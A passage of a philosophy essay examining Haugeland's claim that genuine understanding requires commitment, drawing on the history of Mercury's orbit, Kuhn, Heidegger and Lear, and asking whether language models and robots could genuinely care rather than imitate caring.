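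Mercury was harder. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Measured from Earth, it moves about 5,600 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. About 5,025 of these come from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the point astronomers measure from. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 more. That leaves an excess of 43, which would take three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

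Le Verrier announced the excess in 1859 (his own figure was 38). He repeated the approach that had worked before and proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, even closer to the Sun. A country doctor reported seeing the planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, cross the Sun's face, and two American observers reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878. Nobody could confirm the sightings, and astronomers who photographed later eclipses found nothing large enough to explain the excess.

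In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law of gravity instead. Under that law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall calculated that raising the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's motion. The change also affected the Moon's predicted orbit, and within ten years better calculations of that orbit had ruled it out. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed, without adjusting any number to get the result, that his new theory, general relativity, implied an extra advance of about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

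Le Verrier was right to respond in the same way both times. He couldn't have known in 1859, from the size or shape of Mercury's anomaly, that it would not lead to a new planet as the earlier one had led to Neptune. So resoluteness can't consist in following a rule about when to give up, such as after a certain number of failed searches. Haugeland doesn't supply such a rule, which leaves much to judgement. Even in 1900, after forty years of failure, astronomers had no better theory to use than Newton's, so it's doubtful that they should have abandoned it.

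### Kuhn's crises

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose late essays Haugeland edited with James Conant, described such episodes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn calls normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a framework they take for granted. If a researcher can't solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the framework. Some puzzles always remain unsolved, but occasionally they lead to a crisis, in which researchers begin to argue about the framework itself. Ordinary responsibility is enough for normal science, but a crisis also calls for authentic responsibility.

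Kuhn quotes two physicists on what a crisis is like. Einstein recalled that in the early days of quantum theory it was as if someone had pulled the ground out from under him. Wolfgang Pauli, a few months before Werner Heisenberg's breakthrough of 1925, told a friend that he wished he were a film comedian and had never heard of physics. Their jobs were safe, but a physicist spends years learning which calculations are worth trying and which results to distrust, and much of that skill may become useless if the framework fails. Scientists personally stake that skill on a framework, whether or not they think about it.

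Kuhn's account fits awkwardly with Haugeland's on one point. Kuhn held that scientists don't reject a framework until they have another to adopt, and the history of research on Mercury's orbit supports him. Haugeland's resolute scientist, however, has to face the possibility of giving up the framework with nothing to replace it. Perhaps she can face that possibility even though, in practice, scientists wait for a replacement.

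Kuhn also thought it useful for scientists to disagree about when to give up a theory, because some will then develop the new idea while others make sure that the old one has really failed. If so, a science might still be constrained by how the planets actually move, even though half its members would never abandon Newton and the other half had abandoned him too soon. No individual would need the balance that Haugeland describes. But the two halves would have to care about each other's results, or they would be two sects. To settle the matter, the science would also need some people whom the evidence could persuade either way.

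### What is left after a collapse?

Haugeland described death as a breakdown that "undermines everything", and his readers have asked whether anyone would be left to notice it. *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of ‘Dasein’* reports Adam Beck's complaint that Haugeland seems unable to say what happens next. Hubert Dreyfus wondered whether anything would survive to begin a new world, or whether awareness would simply end. McManus adds the puzzle that if an understanding of what things are collapses because it was never viable, the people who lived by it apparently never understood anything, and Dasein must have been dead all along.

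Crowell defends Haugeland against part of this. According to Pedersen's review of *Giving a Damn*, Crowell points out that for Haugeland things still exist after a breakdown, but have an "essential unintelligibility". They no longer mean anything to us. That would keep Haugeland's view from turning into idealism, since things don't vanish along with our understanding of them. In the same volume, Rouse describes what a person would then need, which he calls love. Someone who loves lets the beloved change her sense of what is possible, whereas an animal, in Rouse's phrase, has only a "narcissistic intentionality", concerned with what it can get from things. After a collapse, a person with the right kind of openness can discover possibilities in things that her old framework left out.

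Openness alone wouldn't have got anyone from Newton to Einstein, though. If Mercury's orbit had been wholly unintelligible, it couldn't have been evidence for one new theory over another, but it was. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated what an earlier version of his theory implied for the perihelion and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for dropping that version. The target of 43 arcseconds came from Newtonian astronomy, because astronomers had to calculate the pull of the other planets before they could find an excess to explain. It remained the right target because general relativity agrees almost exactly with Newton about that pull.

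So the failure of one framework can guide people to a better one, which McManus doubted Haugeland could explain. But this can happen only if less collapses than Haugeland said. Newton's theory is no longer accepted as the basic truth about gravity, but engineers still use it to plan most space flights. Neptune, which astronomers found using the theory, still exists, and those astronomers were not already dead in Haugeland's sense. McManus's puzzle depends on Haugeland's description of collapse as all-or-nothing, and Haugeland could have dropped that description without losing his point about truth.

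### Is this what Heidegger meant?

Most readers of *Being and Time* assume that by death Heidegger means roughly what everyone else means. Thomson puts Paul Edwards, Piotr Hoffman and Stephen Mulhall in this camp. He puts Haugeland, William Blattner and Carol White in a smaller camp, which thinks Heidegger means the collapse of a world. White takes this to be the end of a historical epoch. Blattner's version resembles an episode of depression, in which nothing matters to a person any more. The difference between Blattner and Haugeland is important for the argument about truth. A depressed astronomer may find her work pointless even though there is nothing wrong with it, so her collapse is not evidence about the planets.

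Hoffman told Thomson that a word's meaning can be stretched only so far, and that "death" can't mean something a person lives through. Thomson thinks the smaller camp is much closer to the truth, but that its members leave Heidegger's choice of the word "death" baffling. He also thinks Haugeland and White take liberties with the text.

Thomson's own solution begins with Epicurus, who said that death is never present to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Thomson uses "demise" for the experience of one's world closing for good as the body fails. A dying woman who is awake can feel this happening, but she can't be there once it has happened. A woman who loses every project by which she understood herself, and can't throw herself into any other, is still there to notice that her world has ended. Thomson argues that this collapse is what Heidegger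 means by death, and that through it she experiences the kind of end that demise leads towards but that no one can experience in demise itself. So a person can die in Heidegger's sense and go on living, and most people reach their demise without having died in that sense.

Others reject any reading of this kind. *Possibility Tout Court* describes its interpretation as "diametrically opposed" to world collapse, on the grounds that death offers nothing actual by which anyone could grasp it. If that is right, nobody could point to the physics of 1915 as an example. *Temporal Finitude and Finitude of Possibility* (2007) argues that Heidegger means both our time and our possibilities are limited. Taylor Carman takes dying to be the constant closing off of possibilities, as when someone who becomes a doctor can no longer become the other things she might have been.

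McManus quotes Carman's view that Haugeland's book is best read as "a kind of creative dialogue" with Heidegger. McManus struggles to find in *Being and Time* the idea that observation could overturn our understanding of what things are. Haugeland admitted that Heidegger had left this unfinished, and described his own reading as following the momentum of *Being and Time*.

Haugeland's reading of Heidegger is therefore probably wrong, or at least goes well beyond what Heidegger wrote. This does little to weaken Haugeland's argument about truth. The astronomer who would never give up her law and the one who drops it at once both fail to test it, whatever Heidegger thought. Haugeland would lose Heidegger's authority for the claim and some of the support he drew from Heidegger's descriptions of anxiety.

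### The Crow after the buffalo

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, examined the collapse of the Crow people's world in *Radical Hope* (2006). In the late 1920s, Plenty Coups, a Crow chief in Montana, told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white trapper and writer, but would not talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved to a reservation. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

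Lear asks what would have to be true for Plenty Coups to have meant this literally, though it could also be read as a description of grief or depression. During a battle, a Crow warrior could plant a decorated coup-stick in the ground to show that he would not retreat past it. After the United States government ended war between the tribes, a man could still push the stick into the earth, but he could no longer do what warriors had done with it. He couldn't fail to do it either, because cowardice also required a battle. Lear thinks much of Crow life had depended on hunting and fighting in this way, even cooking a meal, which had helped people prepare for one or the other. If so, the Crow had also lost what counted as something happening.

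Plenty Coups didn't give up. As a boy he had dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The chickadee survives by listening to and learning from others, and the elders took the dream to mean that the Crow should do the same. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, because he hoped for a good life for his people before he had any idea what it would be like. He urged young Crow to go to school. In 1921, at the burial of the Unknown Soldier in Arlington, he laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the tomb.

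This partly answers Hoffman and Beck. People have lived through the end of a way of making sense, described it in words close to those we use for death, and in some cases found a way to carry on. But the Crow case differs from that of Mercury's orbit because nothing had shown that the Crow were wrong about courage. Hunters had killed the buffalo, and a more powerful nation had forbidden the battles. The Crow way of life became unworkable, Haugeland's word for a failed framework, without failing any test. A collapse bears on truth only if it happens because things didn't turn out as people's standards required, and Haugeland's talk of death doesn't distinguish that cause from conquest.

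### Does it take a mortal body?

If death is the failure of a framework, the person who lives by the framework needn't be biologically mortal. An astronomer who never aged could spend two hundred years looking for the planet Vulcan and still have to admit that it wasn't there. So on Haugeland's account, nobody can conclude that a machine lacks genuine understanding merely because it can't die a biological death, though one can still ask whether it has a world that could collapse.

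Mortality might matter less directly. An astronomer with unlimited time could always wait for one more eclipse and would never have to decide whether to give up. A mortal astronomer who has spent thirty years looking for Vulcan will not get them back. This is a reason to agree with *Temporal Finitude and Finitude of Possibility* that limited time and limited possibilities belong together. But she has to decide because looking for Vulcan means missing other observations, and an ageless astronomer would miss them too if she could look for only one thing at each eclipse.

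A person can also die before their commitment is fully tested. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that Vulcan existed, so he never had to respond to another thirty years of photographs that showed no such planet.

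## Does the argument still apply to systems trained on data?

Haugeland wrote mainly about GOFAI. He died in 2010, before neural networks trained on large amounts of data took over the field, so he missed much of the evidence that bears on his view. Brian Cantwell Smith and Joseph Lemelin have since made the fullest attempts to apply his argument to those networks. Smith published his attempt in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and Lemelin published his in 2025, when computers that write fluent prose were no longer a surprise.

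Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* to Haugeland, whom Krishnan (2020) calls Smith's major philosophical interlocutor. He divided intelligence into two kinds, reckoning and judgment. In the abstract of his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he predicted "world-changing reckoning systems" but saw nothing in AI that came close to what judgment requires.

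### Counting islands

Smith began by rejecting the GOFAI designers' assumption that the world comes already divided into distinct objects with definite properties, so that a programmer could give each object a symbol. He compared a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph, an example that appears in the London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate*. On the map, each island has an outline, so anyone can count them. The bay also has rocks that may or may not be big enough to count as islands. In a passage quoted in Lucy Keer's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), Smith says there is probably no definite answer to whether such a rock is an island.

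People still have to treat the bay as containing islands if they want to sail round one or build a cabin on one. Smith called this registering the world, which means finding it intelligible as objects, properties and relations in a way that supports what one is trying to do. A sailor may register a bare rock as a hazard, and a birdwatcher may register it as a nesting site. GOFAI programs did not register the world, because their programmers had already done so. Hauser, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the kind of program that might suggest boiling a kidney to treat an infection. That would cure the infection but kill the patient, and the program had no information about kidneys beyond what somebody had typed in.

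Smith conceded a good deal to machine learning. A network that learns to recognize cats finds weak correlations among huge numbers of pixels, without anyone telling it what objects there are. Smith thought these networks work so well because they can represent detail that words leave out. Much of that detail disappears when the network produces a label or a credit score, which Hauser calls conceptual collapse. Smith doubted that "explainable AI" would help, since an explanation in ordinary concepts would lose the same detail. He did not think being artificial was itself the obstacle, and according to Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021), he left room for a genuinely intelligent machine.

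### Caring which stick it is

Smith used "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. A harbour computer does this when it combines a chart with a tide table and predicts four metres of water over a sandbar. Suppose a storm has moved the bar, and a pilot sees waves breaking where the water should be deep. He stops relying on the figure because, when a representation doesn't match the world, he takes the representation to be wrong. Smith called this deference to the world and thought judgment required it.

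Smith also thought the pilot has to care about the difference between the figure and the water. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that there must be right and wrong for a system, and "that difference must matter, to it." Haugeland had said much the same about chess players who refuse to accept an illegal position. Smith extended the point to everything that anyone takes to be an object.

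Keer quotes one of Smith's examples, in which a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. A person might have been fooled too, but when she found out, she would say that the file was on the wrong stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". The two sticks may affect the computer in the same way at the moment of copying, so he thought that sensors and a body would not be enough to give a machine judgment. It would also need representations that kept track of things out of its reach, and social practices that held it to them.

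This example is a weaker argument against current AI agents. An agent can record a stick's serial number, compare it after copying, and report that the file went to the wrong stick. Smith could answer that people invented serial numbers and taught the agent to use them, but people also learn most of their distinctions from others. A better answer would be that the agent doesn't care where the file went.

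*The Sensation Modulating Network*, a 2026 preprint, claims to quantify Smith's distinctions with measures that separate self, world and other in a system with a body. Even if the measures work, a system could distinguish itself from the world without caring about either.

### Deferring to text

Smith praised networks that learn from raw data, but language models learn mostly from sentences, in which people have already divided the world into islands, kidneys and cats. Mitchell, a computer scientist, says that such models get the world "on a silver platter". In this respect they resemble GOFAI programs, although they draw on vastly more human descriptions and combine them in much more nuanced ways. But children also learn from adults what counts as an island. Where a learner's categories come from matters less than whether she can go and look for herself, and then correct what she was taught.

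Training involves something like deference, since the software adjusts the model to fit the text and never the reverse. But the text can be wrong about the world. If a thousand web pages repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, predicting the next copy of that sentence counts as correct, and training makes the model more likely to predict it again. A learner that adjusts to fit every sentence is also rather like the astronomer who drops her law at the first stray reading. A trained model's output will often describe the claim about brains as a myth, but only because the training data also includes text from people who checked the claim.

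One might train a system on video or robot sensor data instead. The AI researcher Yann LeCun advocates systems that build a "world model" by predicting what they will observe. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects, drawing on Brandom, that a world model is "a representation without a practice". Every representation leaves something out, and nothing in the system determines which omissions are mistakes. A road map without footpaths works for a driver but not for a hiker, and nothing in the map determines which of them will use it. The objection goes a little too far, because when a ball bounces in a direction the system did not predict, the ball's actual path shows that the prediction was wrong. Engineers still decide how much each kind of error counts, but this kind of correction is closer to the example of the pilot and the sandbar than anything text alone provides.

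Deferring to the world raises a separate problem when people rely on a system's output, because their reliance can make the output true. Hauser points out that AI systems increasingly create parts of social reality, such as credit scores. Suppose a low score leads a bank to charge a man so much interest that he can't repay his loan. The score now looks accurate, even to someone who checks it against the world. A person with good judgment would have to ask whether the man would have repaid the loan at a lower rate.

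### How much does judgment include?

Keer admits that she can't tell which parts of Smith's account describe a specific mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. Judgment, as Smith describes it, ranges from taking an object to be an object to wisdom and even virtue, but someone can have the first without the last. A burglar who notices that the necklace in the display case is a copy, and goes looking for the original, knows the difference between an object and its representation as well as anyone does, but he isn't virtuous. So a machine might fall far short of Smith's ideal and still take objects to be objects.

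Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, argues that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealized, and that its implications for when and how people should use AI are less clear than he suggests. People often fail to meet his standard too, and for some decisions it may matter more whether people or machines make fewer or less serious mistakes. That comparison concerns whom to trust with a decision, and a system could deserve trust without understanding anything. But people's failures also create a problem for the argument about understanding, because if a thoughtless person still understands what he is talking about, a machine's lack of judgment doesn't show that it fails to understand.

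### Additive and transformative views

Lemelin sees no sign of a limit on what language models can produce, so his argument in *Haugeland's understanding* can't depend on their making mistakes. He thinks many people on both sides of the debate hold what he calls an additive view. Some expect models to understand once engineers have added enough parameters, data or modules. Others deny that models understand, but only because they think the models' machinery, otherwise the same as ours, lacks one special feature, such as a sense of self.

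Lemelin adapted the term from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who applied it to people and animals. On an additive theory, a woman and her dog see a gate in the same way, and she can also reason about what she sees. Boyle prefers a transformative theory, on which the ability to reason changes what seeing is for her. On this theory, she and the dog share only a general structure, which each realizes differently. Similarly, knowing German changes how a station announcement sounds to a German speaker, rather than adding a meaning to the same stream of noise that a tourist who doesn't know the language hears.

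According to Lemelin, caring changes reading in the same way. Functionalists often argue that people and computers might both read, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly in different ways. Lemelin replies that two capacities are not equivalent just because they produce the same results.

To explain what caring transforms, Lemelin matches three of Haugeland's holisms to the present, the past and the future. He associates the rules by which an observer interprets chess moves with the present, because they stay fixed. Common sense comes from the past, because people inherit it from their upbringing and culture. Following a story involves the future, because a reader anticipates how it will turn out. Heidegger's care has the same three aspects, which for the skipper were her torn net, the debt she started with and the boat she hoped to pay for. None of the three can exist without the others,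 so Lemelin concludes that engineers can't produce understanding by meeting Haugeland's conditions one at a time. He takes existential holism to be the other three holisms joined in the life of someone to whom that life matters.

The match is fairly loose. Chess involves past, present and future, since making sense of a move depends on earlier ones and a player also has to look ahead. Lemelin can allow for this, since he separates the three only to explain them. But he also compares following a story with attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that relate each word to others elsewhere in the text. If a model can connect an earlier clue, the current sentence and a likely ending, then connecting past, present and future doesn't distinguish a reader from a machine, so caring has to.

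### Nothing to be wrong about

Lemelin concludes that language models do not understand because entities "are not available for them in the first place." His example is a biologist who studies cell division. She has to attend closely to what she observes and to the norms of her discipline, which determine what is possible for a cell. Doing this well matters to her goals and to her sense of who she is. Lemelin thinks only this kind of caring lets her pick out cells as things she can be right or wrong about.

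This implies, oddly, that a chatbot that writes that human cells normally have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46, has not made a mistake about cells, because cells are not available to it as something to be mistaken about. Only its readers can count the sentence as false, much as only the owner of Dennett's vending machine can say which coins it should accept. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers one question, but it is harder to accept for an agent that looks for a missing file, finds it under another name and withdraws its earlier report that someone had deleted it. The agent at least behaves as though the file were available to it.

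### What difference should caring make?

We can see that the German speaker understands the announcement because she walks to the new platform while the tourist waits at the old one. Boyle's contrast also starts from a visible difference, since the woman can explain why she thinks the gate is unlocked and her dog cannot. Lemelin adopts Boyle's distinction without a similar difference for it to explain, since he names nothing that a caring reader could write and an uncaring model could not.

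This is awkward for a follower of Haugeland, who thought a standard was testable only if it had an excluded zone, a range of conceivable results that it rules out. If no possible answer, explanation or correction from a model would count against Lemelin's thesis, the thesis has no excluded zone, and better models can't refute it.

Lemelin might reply that he is saying what understanding is, not predicting what machines will do. Such a claim can be true even if it makes no difference to performance. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery because the central bank did not issue it. Likewise, the fact that a caring reader and an uncaring one might write the same words is not enough reason to reject Lemelin's view. But the police can investigate where a banknote came from. Lemelin doesn't identify any fact about a model's history or inner workings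 that would play the same role, so it is unclear what anyone should investigate to find out whether a model understands.

Some versions of the argument make predictions. In 2021, Schrier wrote that no existing algorithm could "even in principle" balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Chatbots now often point out that a question rests on a false assumption, and they decline some requests on moral grounds, though they do neither reliably. If this behavior counts as balking or expressing outrage, his claim no longer holds. He could reply that the objections mean nothing to the chatbot, but then his claim was not a prediction about behavior.

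*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which also draws on Heidegger, argues that people and machines differ in what they could undergo. People often follow a way of thinking for years without questioning it, as a machine does, but they can in principle feel the anxiety that calls their projects into question. This avoids Pamuk's objection, because a person who never lives up to the ideal might still be capable of that anxiety. But the capacity is very hard to check for, because a man who has never felt this anxiety and a model that has never shown any sign of it have the same record. The claim that only the man could feel it must therefore rest on how each of them is made.

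The paper's reason is that the emotions of living things involve real stakes. A zebra's fear is connected to the fact that a lion can kill it. Schrier similarly suggests that a machine may lack a body that would suffer the consequences of its decisions, and reports Smith's view that all living creatures have some commitment to the world. Haugeland could not have used this reason without changing his view of animals, since he thought that a zebra's intentionality was ersatz too. It is also easy to build a machine whose decisions have consequences for its body. A robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges the distance to its charger will stop with a flat battery, but few people would say that it cares.

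### Could caring arrive gradually?

Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) accepts Haugeland's claim that computers don't give a damn, but argues that they might come to do so by degrees, as human intelligence evolved from creatures that had nothing like it. It argues that developers now select among AI systems much as breeders select among animals, and already prefer cars that brake for pedestrians. A 2020 model could retain about 3,000 words of a conversation, while GPT-4 could retain about 24,000, but the essay calls this only an incremental step towards a real awareness of time.

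This looks like the additive view that Lemelin rejects, and he could fairly say that a longer memory is not the same as a past that matters. But a gradual process can produce a difference in kind, as when water gets steadily hotter and then boils. People who think caring transforms understanding must believe something similar happened in human evolution and happens again as each infant grows up. They can still deny that people and present models have the same capacity, but it doesn't follow that further training will never produce a system that cares. Lemelin does not draw that conclusion, and he describes the conditions for understanding as applying to any system, natural or artificial.

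### Where does the indifference come from?

The argument then depends on whether present models care. Lemelin says that because entities are not available to them, they show a "demonstrated indifference" to what is at stake in language. But he has already said that caring makes entities available. So he explains the models' indifference by their lack of a world, and their lack of a world by their not caring. He might accept this circle, since he thinks that caring and having a world are two aspects of the same thing. But the circle gives someone who doubts that the models are indifferent no independent reason to believe that they are.

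Lemelin does not really argue from how the models are built. He describes them as predicting text using complex statistics, but does not explain why a system that works this way could not care. He quotes Haugeland's remark that machines have no personality, but that remark was about the machines of 1979. He also mentions that models apparently lack a self, but he does so while describing the additive view, which he goes on to reject.

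His only example of this indifference is in a footnote, which cites a 2024 news report about a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that one company's chatbot led her son to kill himself. Even if a court found that the chatbot had contributed to the death, this would not show that language models are indifferent by nature. People who are capable of caring also do terrible harm, through cruelty, ignorance or inattention. Nor would a chatbot show that it cared about people in danger by always directing them to a doctor.

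Lemelin's example of a biologist suggests better evidence. He says that taking responsibility in her field includes questioning results that don't fit or that other researchers can't reproduce, and being open to abandoning the framework itself. An observer can look for these things. If models never did any of them unless told to, that would support his view of present systems. If a model did them persistently, even when this interfered with its other aims, Lemelin would have to decide whether the model cares or whether nothing a machine does could count as caring.

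## Could a machine's commitment be real rather than imitated?

Functionalists have a general reason to think that something a machine does could count as caring. Applied to commitment, their argument runs as follows:

1. Commitment is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Certain things set it off, and it leads the system to do certain others.
2. We can list what it does.
3. Nothing on the list requires a living body or a human being.
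4. So a machine organised to do everything on the list would be committed, and would not merely be imitating commitment.

Haugeland never listed the signs of commitment, but his account implies the same five that the OPERA physicists showed: noticing violations of a standard, refusing to accept them, working to repair them, persisting when that requires sacrifice, and giving up a failed standard for good reason.

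Imagine a robot that maps a mountain range by measuring the angles between summits. It requires the angles of each triangle to add up to 180 degrees, as they do on a flat surface. For one triangle, with sides of about 68 kilometres, the robot gets 10 arcseconds too many and flags the excess. It could take a third of the excess off each angle, but it leaves the triangle off the map instead. It checks its instruments and measures again, although this makes it miss a deadline it otherwise works hard to meet. After some months it finds that every large triangle has an excess of about one arcsecond for each 197 square kilometres of area. It then drops the 180-degree requirement and adopts the geometry of a curved surface, which predicts exactly this excess.

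The robot's behaviour alone is not enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table of prewritten ones. A similar table could list an action for the robot after every possible series of readings, and the discrepancy would then play no part in a search for its cause. The functionalist can rule out such a machine by requiring that the internal states that register the violation also drive the refusal, the search and the eventual change of standard.

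Haugeland could accept the third premise, because in the 2006 interview he based his denial on what computational machines cannot do, not on what they are made of. So he has to deny either that the list captures commitment or that a computer could do everything on it.

### Is it enough to be predictable?

Most recent authors argue about belief, desire and understanding, so extending their arguments to commitment takes some work. Dennett's argument is the easiest to extend, and *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies it to language models. Dennett credits a thing with beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, a method he calls the intentional stance. He reserves it for cases where predicting from the thing's physics or design is impractical.

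On this view, if we can predict that the robot will go back up the mountain only by supposing that it wants its triangles to be right, then it does want that. It doesn't matter that engineers gave it the aim. Dennett thinks our own intentionality is derivative too, because natural selection built us much as engineers build machines.

In "Pattern and Being" (1993), Haugeland argued against Dennett that taking a stance towards something means insisting that it meet certain standards. An observer who credits the robot with beliefs expects its behaviour to make sense given those beliefs, and must withdraw the description if the behaviour keeps failing to make sense. So Dennett's account seems to rely on observers who are already committed in Haugeland's sense. Dennett can answer that the pattern in the robot's behaviour would exist even if nobody observed it. That seems right, but it doesn't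 explain what observers are doing when they insist that a description fit the facts.

Dennett also warns against attributing more than prediction requires. A thermostat can't tell rooms from anything else, so at most it believes that something is too something, not that the room is too hot. Likewise, before we credit the robot with caring about triangles, we need behaviour that we wouldn't predict from a simpler aim, such as producing maps its owners will accept.

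Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that he had been in Rome that day, and named Berdychiv as the place for an admirer to visit. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these replies only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there, though on another trial it put the wedding in Paris. He describes such models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because he credits them with millions of beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Taking the intentional stance means attributing the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and he thinks language models have no needs because they don't have to keep themselves going or reproduce.

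For Haugeland, one desire of the right kind might be enough for real commitment, since his example of commitment is someone who insists on playing chess. Frankish's chat game includes a rule that replies should be truthful, so a model devoted to the game would have to care whether the wedding was in Berdychiv or Paris. But Frankish attributes the desire to play only because it is the minimum needed to make sense of the model's replies. He compares language models to a network trained to predict the moves in millions of human chess games, which might play fairly well but would occasionally make an illegal move that Haugeland's chess player would object to.

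### Turning the argument around

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much bolder conclusion than Frankish, and insist that they are not functionalists. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of understanding, not what understanding consists in, and that understanding is in turn evidence of beliefs, desires and plans. A critic might object that we can imagine a system that behaves as we do but has no mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that evidence can be good without being conclusive. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to suspect him even though he could be innocent.

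"Going Whole Hog" calls arguments like Haugeland's a "Game of Lacks", in which a critic claims that understanding requires something models lack. One reply is that understanding doesn't require it, which is best shown by finding a person who understands without it. Another is to accept the requirement and infer from a model's understanding that the model meets it. Suppose Smith has signed a confession to shooting Jones. A sceptic objects that the murderer must have owned a gun, and that most people in the area don't own one. The sensible conclusion is that Smith owns a gun. Similarly, if understanding requires caring, and ChatGPT understands, then ChatGPT cares.

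But Smith's confession is good evidence against him before anyone asks about the gun. By contrast, if understanding requires caring, ChatGPT's answers show understanding only if they also show caring. Naming the capital of Spain seems to be very weak evidence of caring. If something that cared about nothing could name the capital just as easily, the answer doesn't show understanding in Haugeland's sense either. The reversal works better against a critic who has no independent reason to think that models are indifferent, and Lemelin offered very little reason.

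### A storm and a sum

In his 1980 paper on the Chinese room, Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. He thought we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand, either. But a calculator doesn't merely simulate addition. John McCarthy's *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987), a draft by one of the founders of AI, compares asking whether a person or a program manipulates ideas to asking whether a pocket calculator adds numbers. When someone enters 7 + 8 and the calculator displays 15, there is no further, real addition left for it to do.

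A storm consists of moving air and water, which a simulation of one doesn't contain. Adding is getting from numbers to their sum, and anything that does this is adding. McCarthy also mentions a case that resembles both. He suggests that the amounts of certain hormones may help determine people's decisions, in which case a programmer could add simulated hormones to the program. But he notes that the same substance might both digest food and signal that a person is full. A simulated version could send the signal but couldn't digest food.

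The functionalist thinks that what matters about caring is what it leads someone to look for, refuse and give up. McCarthy's draft review of Haugeland's book doesn't support this view, because it never discusses caring, even though the book contains Haugeland's claim about ego involvement. McCarthy complains instead that Haugeland treated AI as a study of the human mind rather than as a branch of computer science, and that he left out mathematical logic and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge). McCarthy does think it inessential whether intelligence runs on electronics, on neurochemistry or on a person manipulating pieces of paper, but he doesn't extend that claim to caring.

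What a system is connected to also matters. Autopilot software doesn't fly anything in a simulator, but it flies an aircraft when connected to the controls. Similarly, the mapping robot's program would find only invented discrepancies if engineers ran it on invented mountains, but in the field the discrepancies come from real summits and the repairs change a real map. So the robot's checking is real, whether or not the robot cares.

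Cappelen and Dever argue that imitation can turn into the real thing. They start with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to his trainer's posture. They then imagine Clever Mathematician, who constructs proofs by watching his audience. If people's eyes light up as he begins to draw a tangent, he keeps drawing it. He can prove lemmas this way and use them to prove theorems, and Cappelen and Dever think that at some point he is simply a mathematician. They say the same about language models that imitate talk about planning, because the imitation is so flexible and sensitive to detail.

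Perhaps Clever Mathematician can do mathematics, but he isn't committed to it. If his audience began to approve of an invalid step, he would take it and have no reason to look for a mistake. So a system guided only by other people's approval could acquire a real ability by imitation without being committed to the standards of what it does.

### When training supplies the signs

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who worked on language models at Google, describes a conversation with the company's chatbot LaMDA. He asked whether it was right to neuter puppies, and LaMDA returned a blank. The system generated about twenty candidate replies at a time and filtered out unsuitable ones, so a blank meant that the filter had rejected them all. When he remarked on the pause, LaMDA replied, "I have to go now." These words would suggest a refusal if a person said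 them, but LaMDA wasn't refusing anything, since it had nowhere to go and, as he notes, would have kept replying however often it protested.

Cappelen and Dever asked Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, what it wanted. Claude said, among other things, that it feels "compelled to correct" a mistake when it realises it has made one. That sounds like two of the five marks. But people constantly write such things in the text that models learn from, and developers have good reason to reward a model for writing them too.

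A sign is evidence of commitment only if committed systems are more likely to show it than uncommitted ones. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is committed, and that 95 per cent of committed systems recheck a suspicious reading but only 5 per cent of uncommitted ones do. If this system rechecks, the chance that it is committed rises to about 68 per cent. If developers have trained uncommitted systems to recheck just as often as committed ones, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

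Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think that critics use arguments from training too freely. Explaining a model's behavior by its training undermines a mental explanation only if the two compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete. For example, a model trained to predict what comes after "2 + 2 =" may do so by learning arithmetic. But Grzankowski and his co-authors concede that the explanations do compete for conscious experience. Models learn from text full of people's reports of their experiences, which may be enough to explain why the models produce similar reports.

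Some marks of commitment can be imitated without being real, but others can't. A model can copy the sentence "I take full responsibility" from its training text. The mapping robot can't copy the discovery that its tripod has slipped, because nobody has written about this tripod. If training makes the robot good at finding such faults, it really finds them, just as a trained swimmer really swims.

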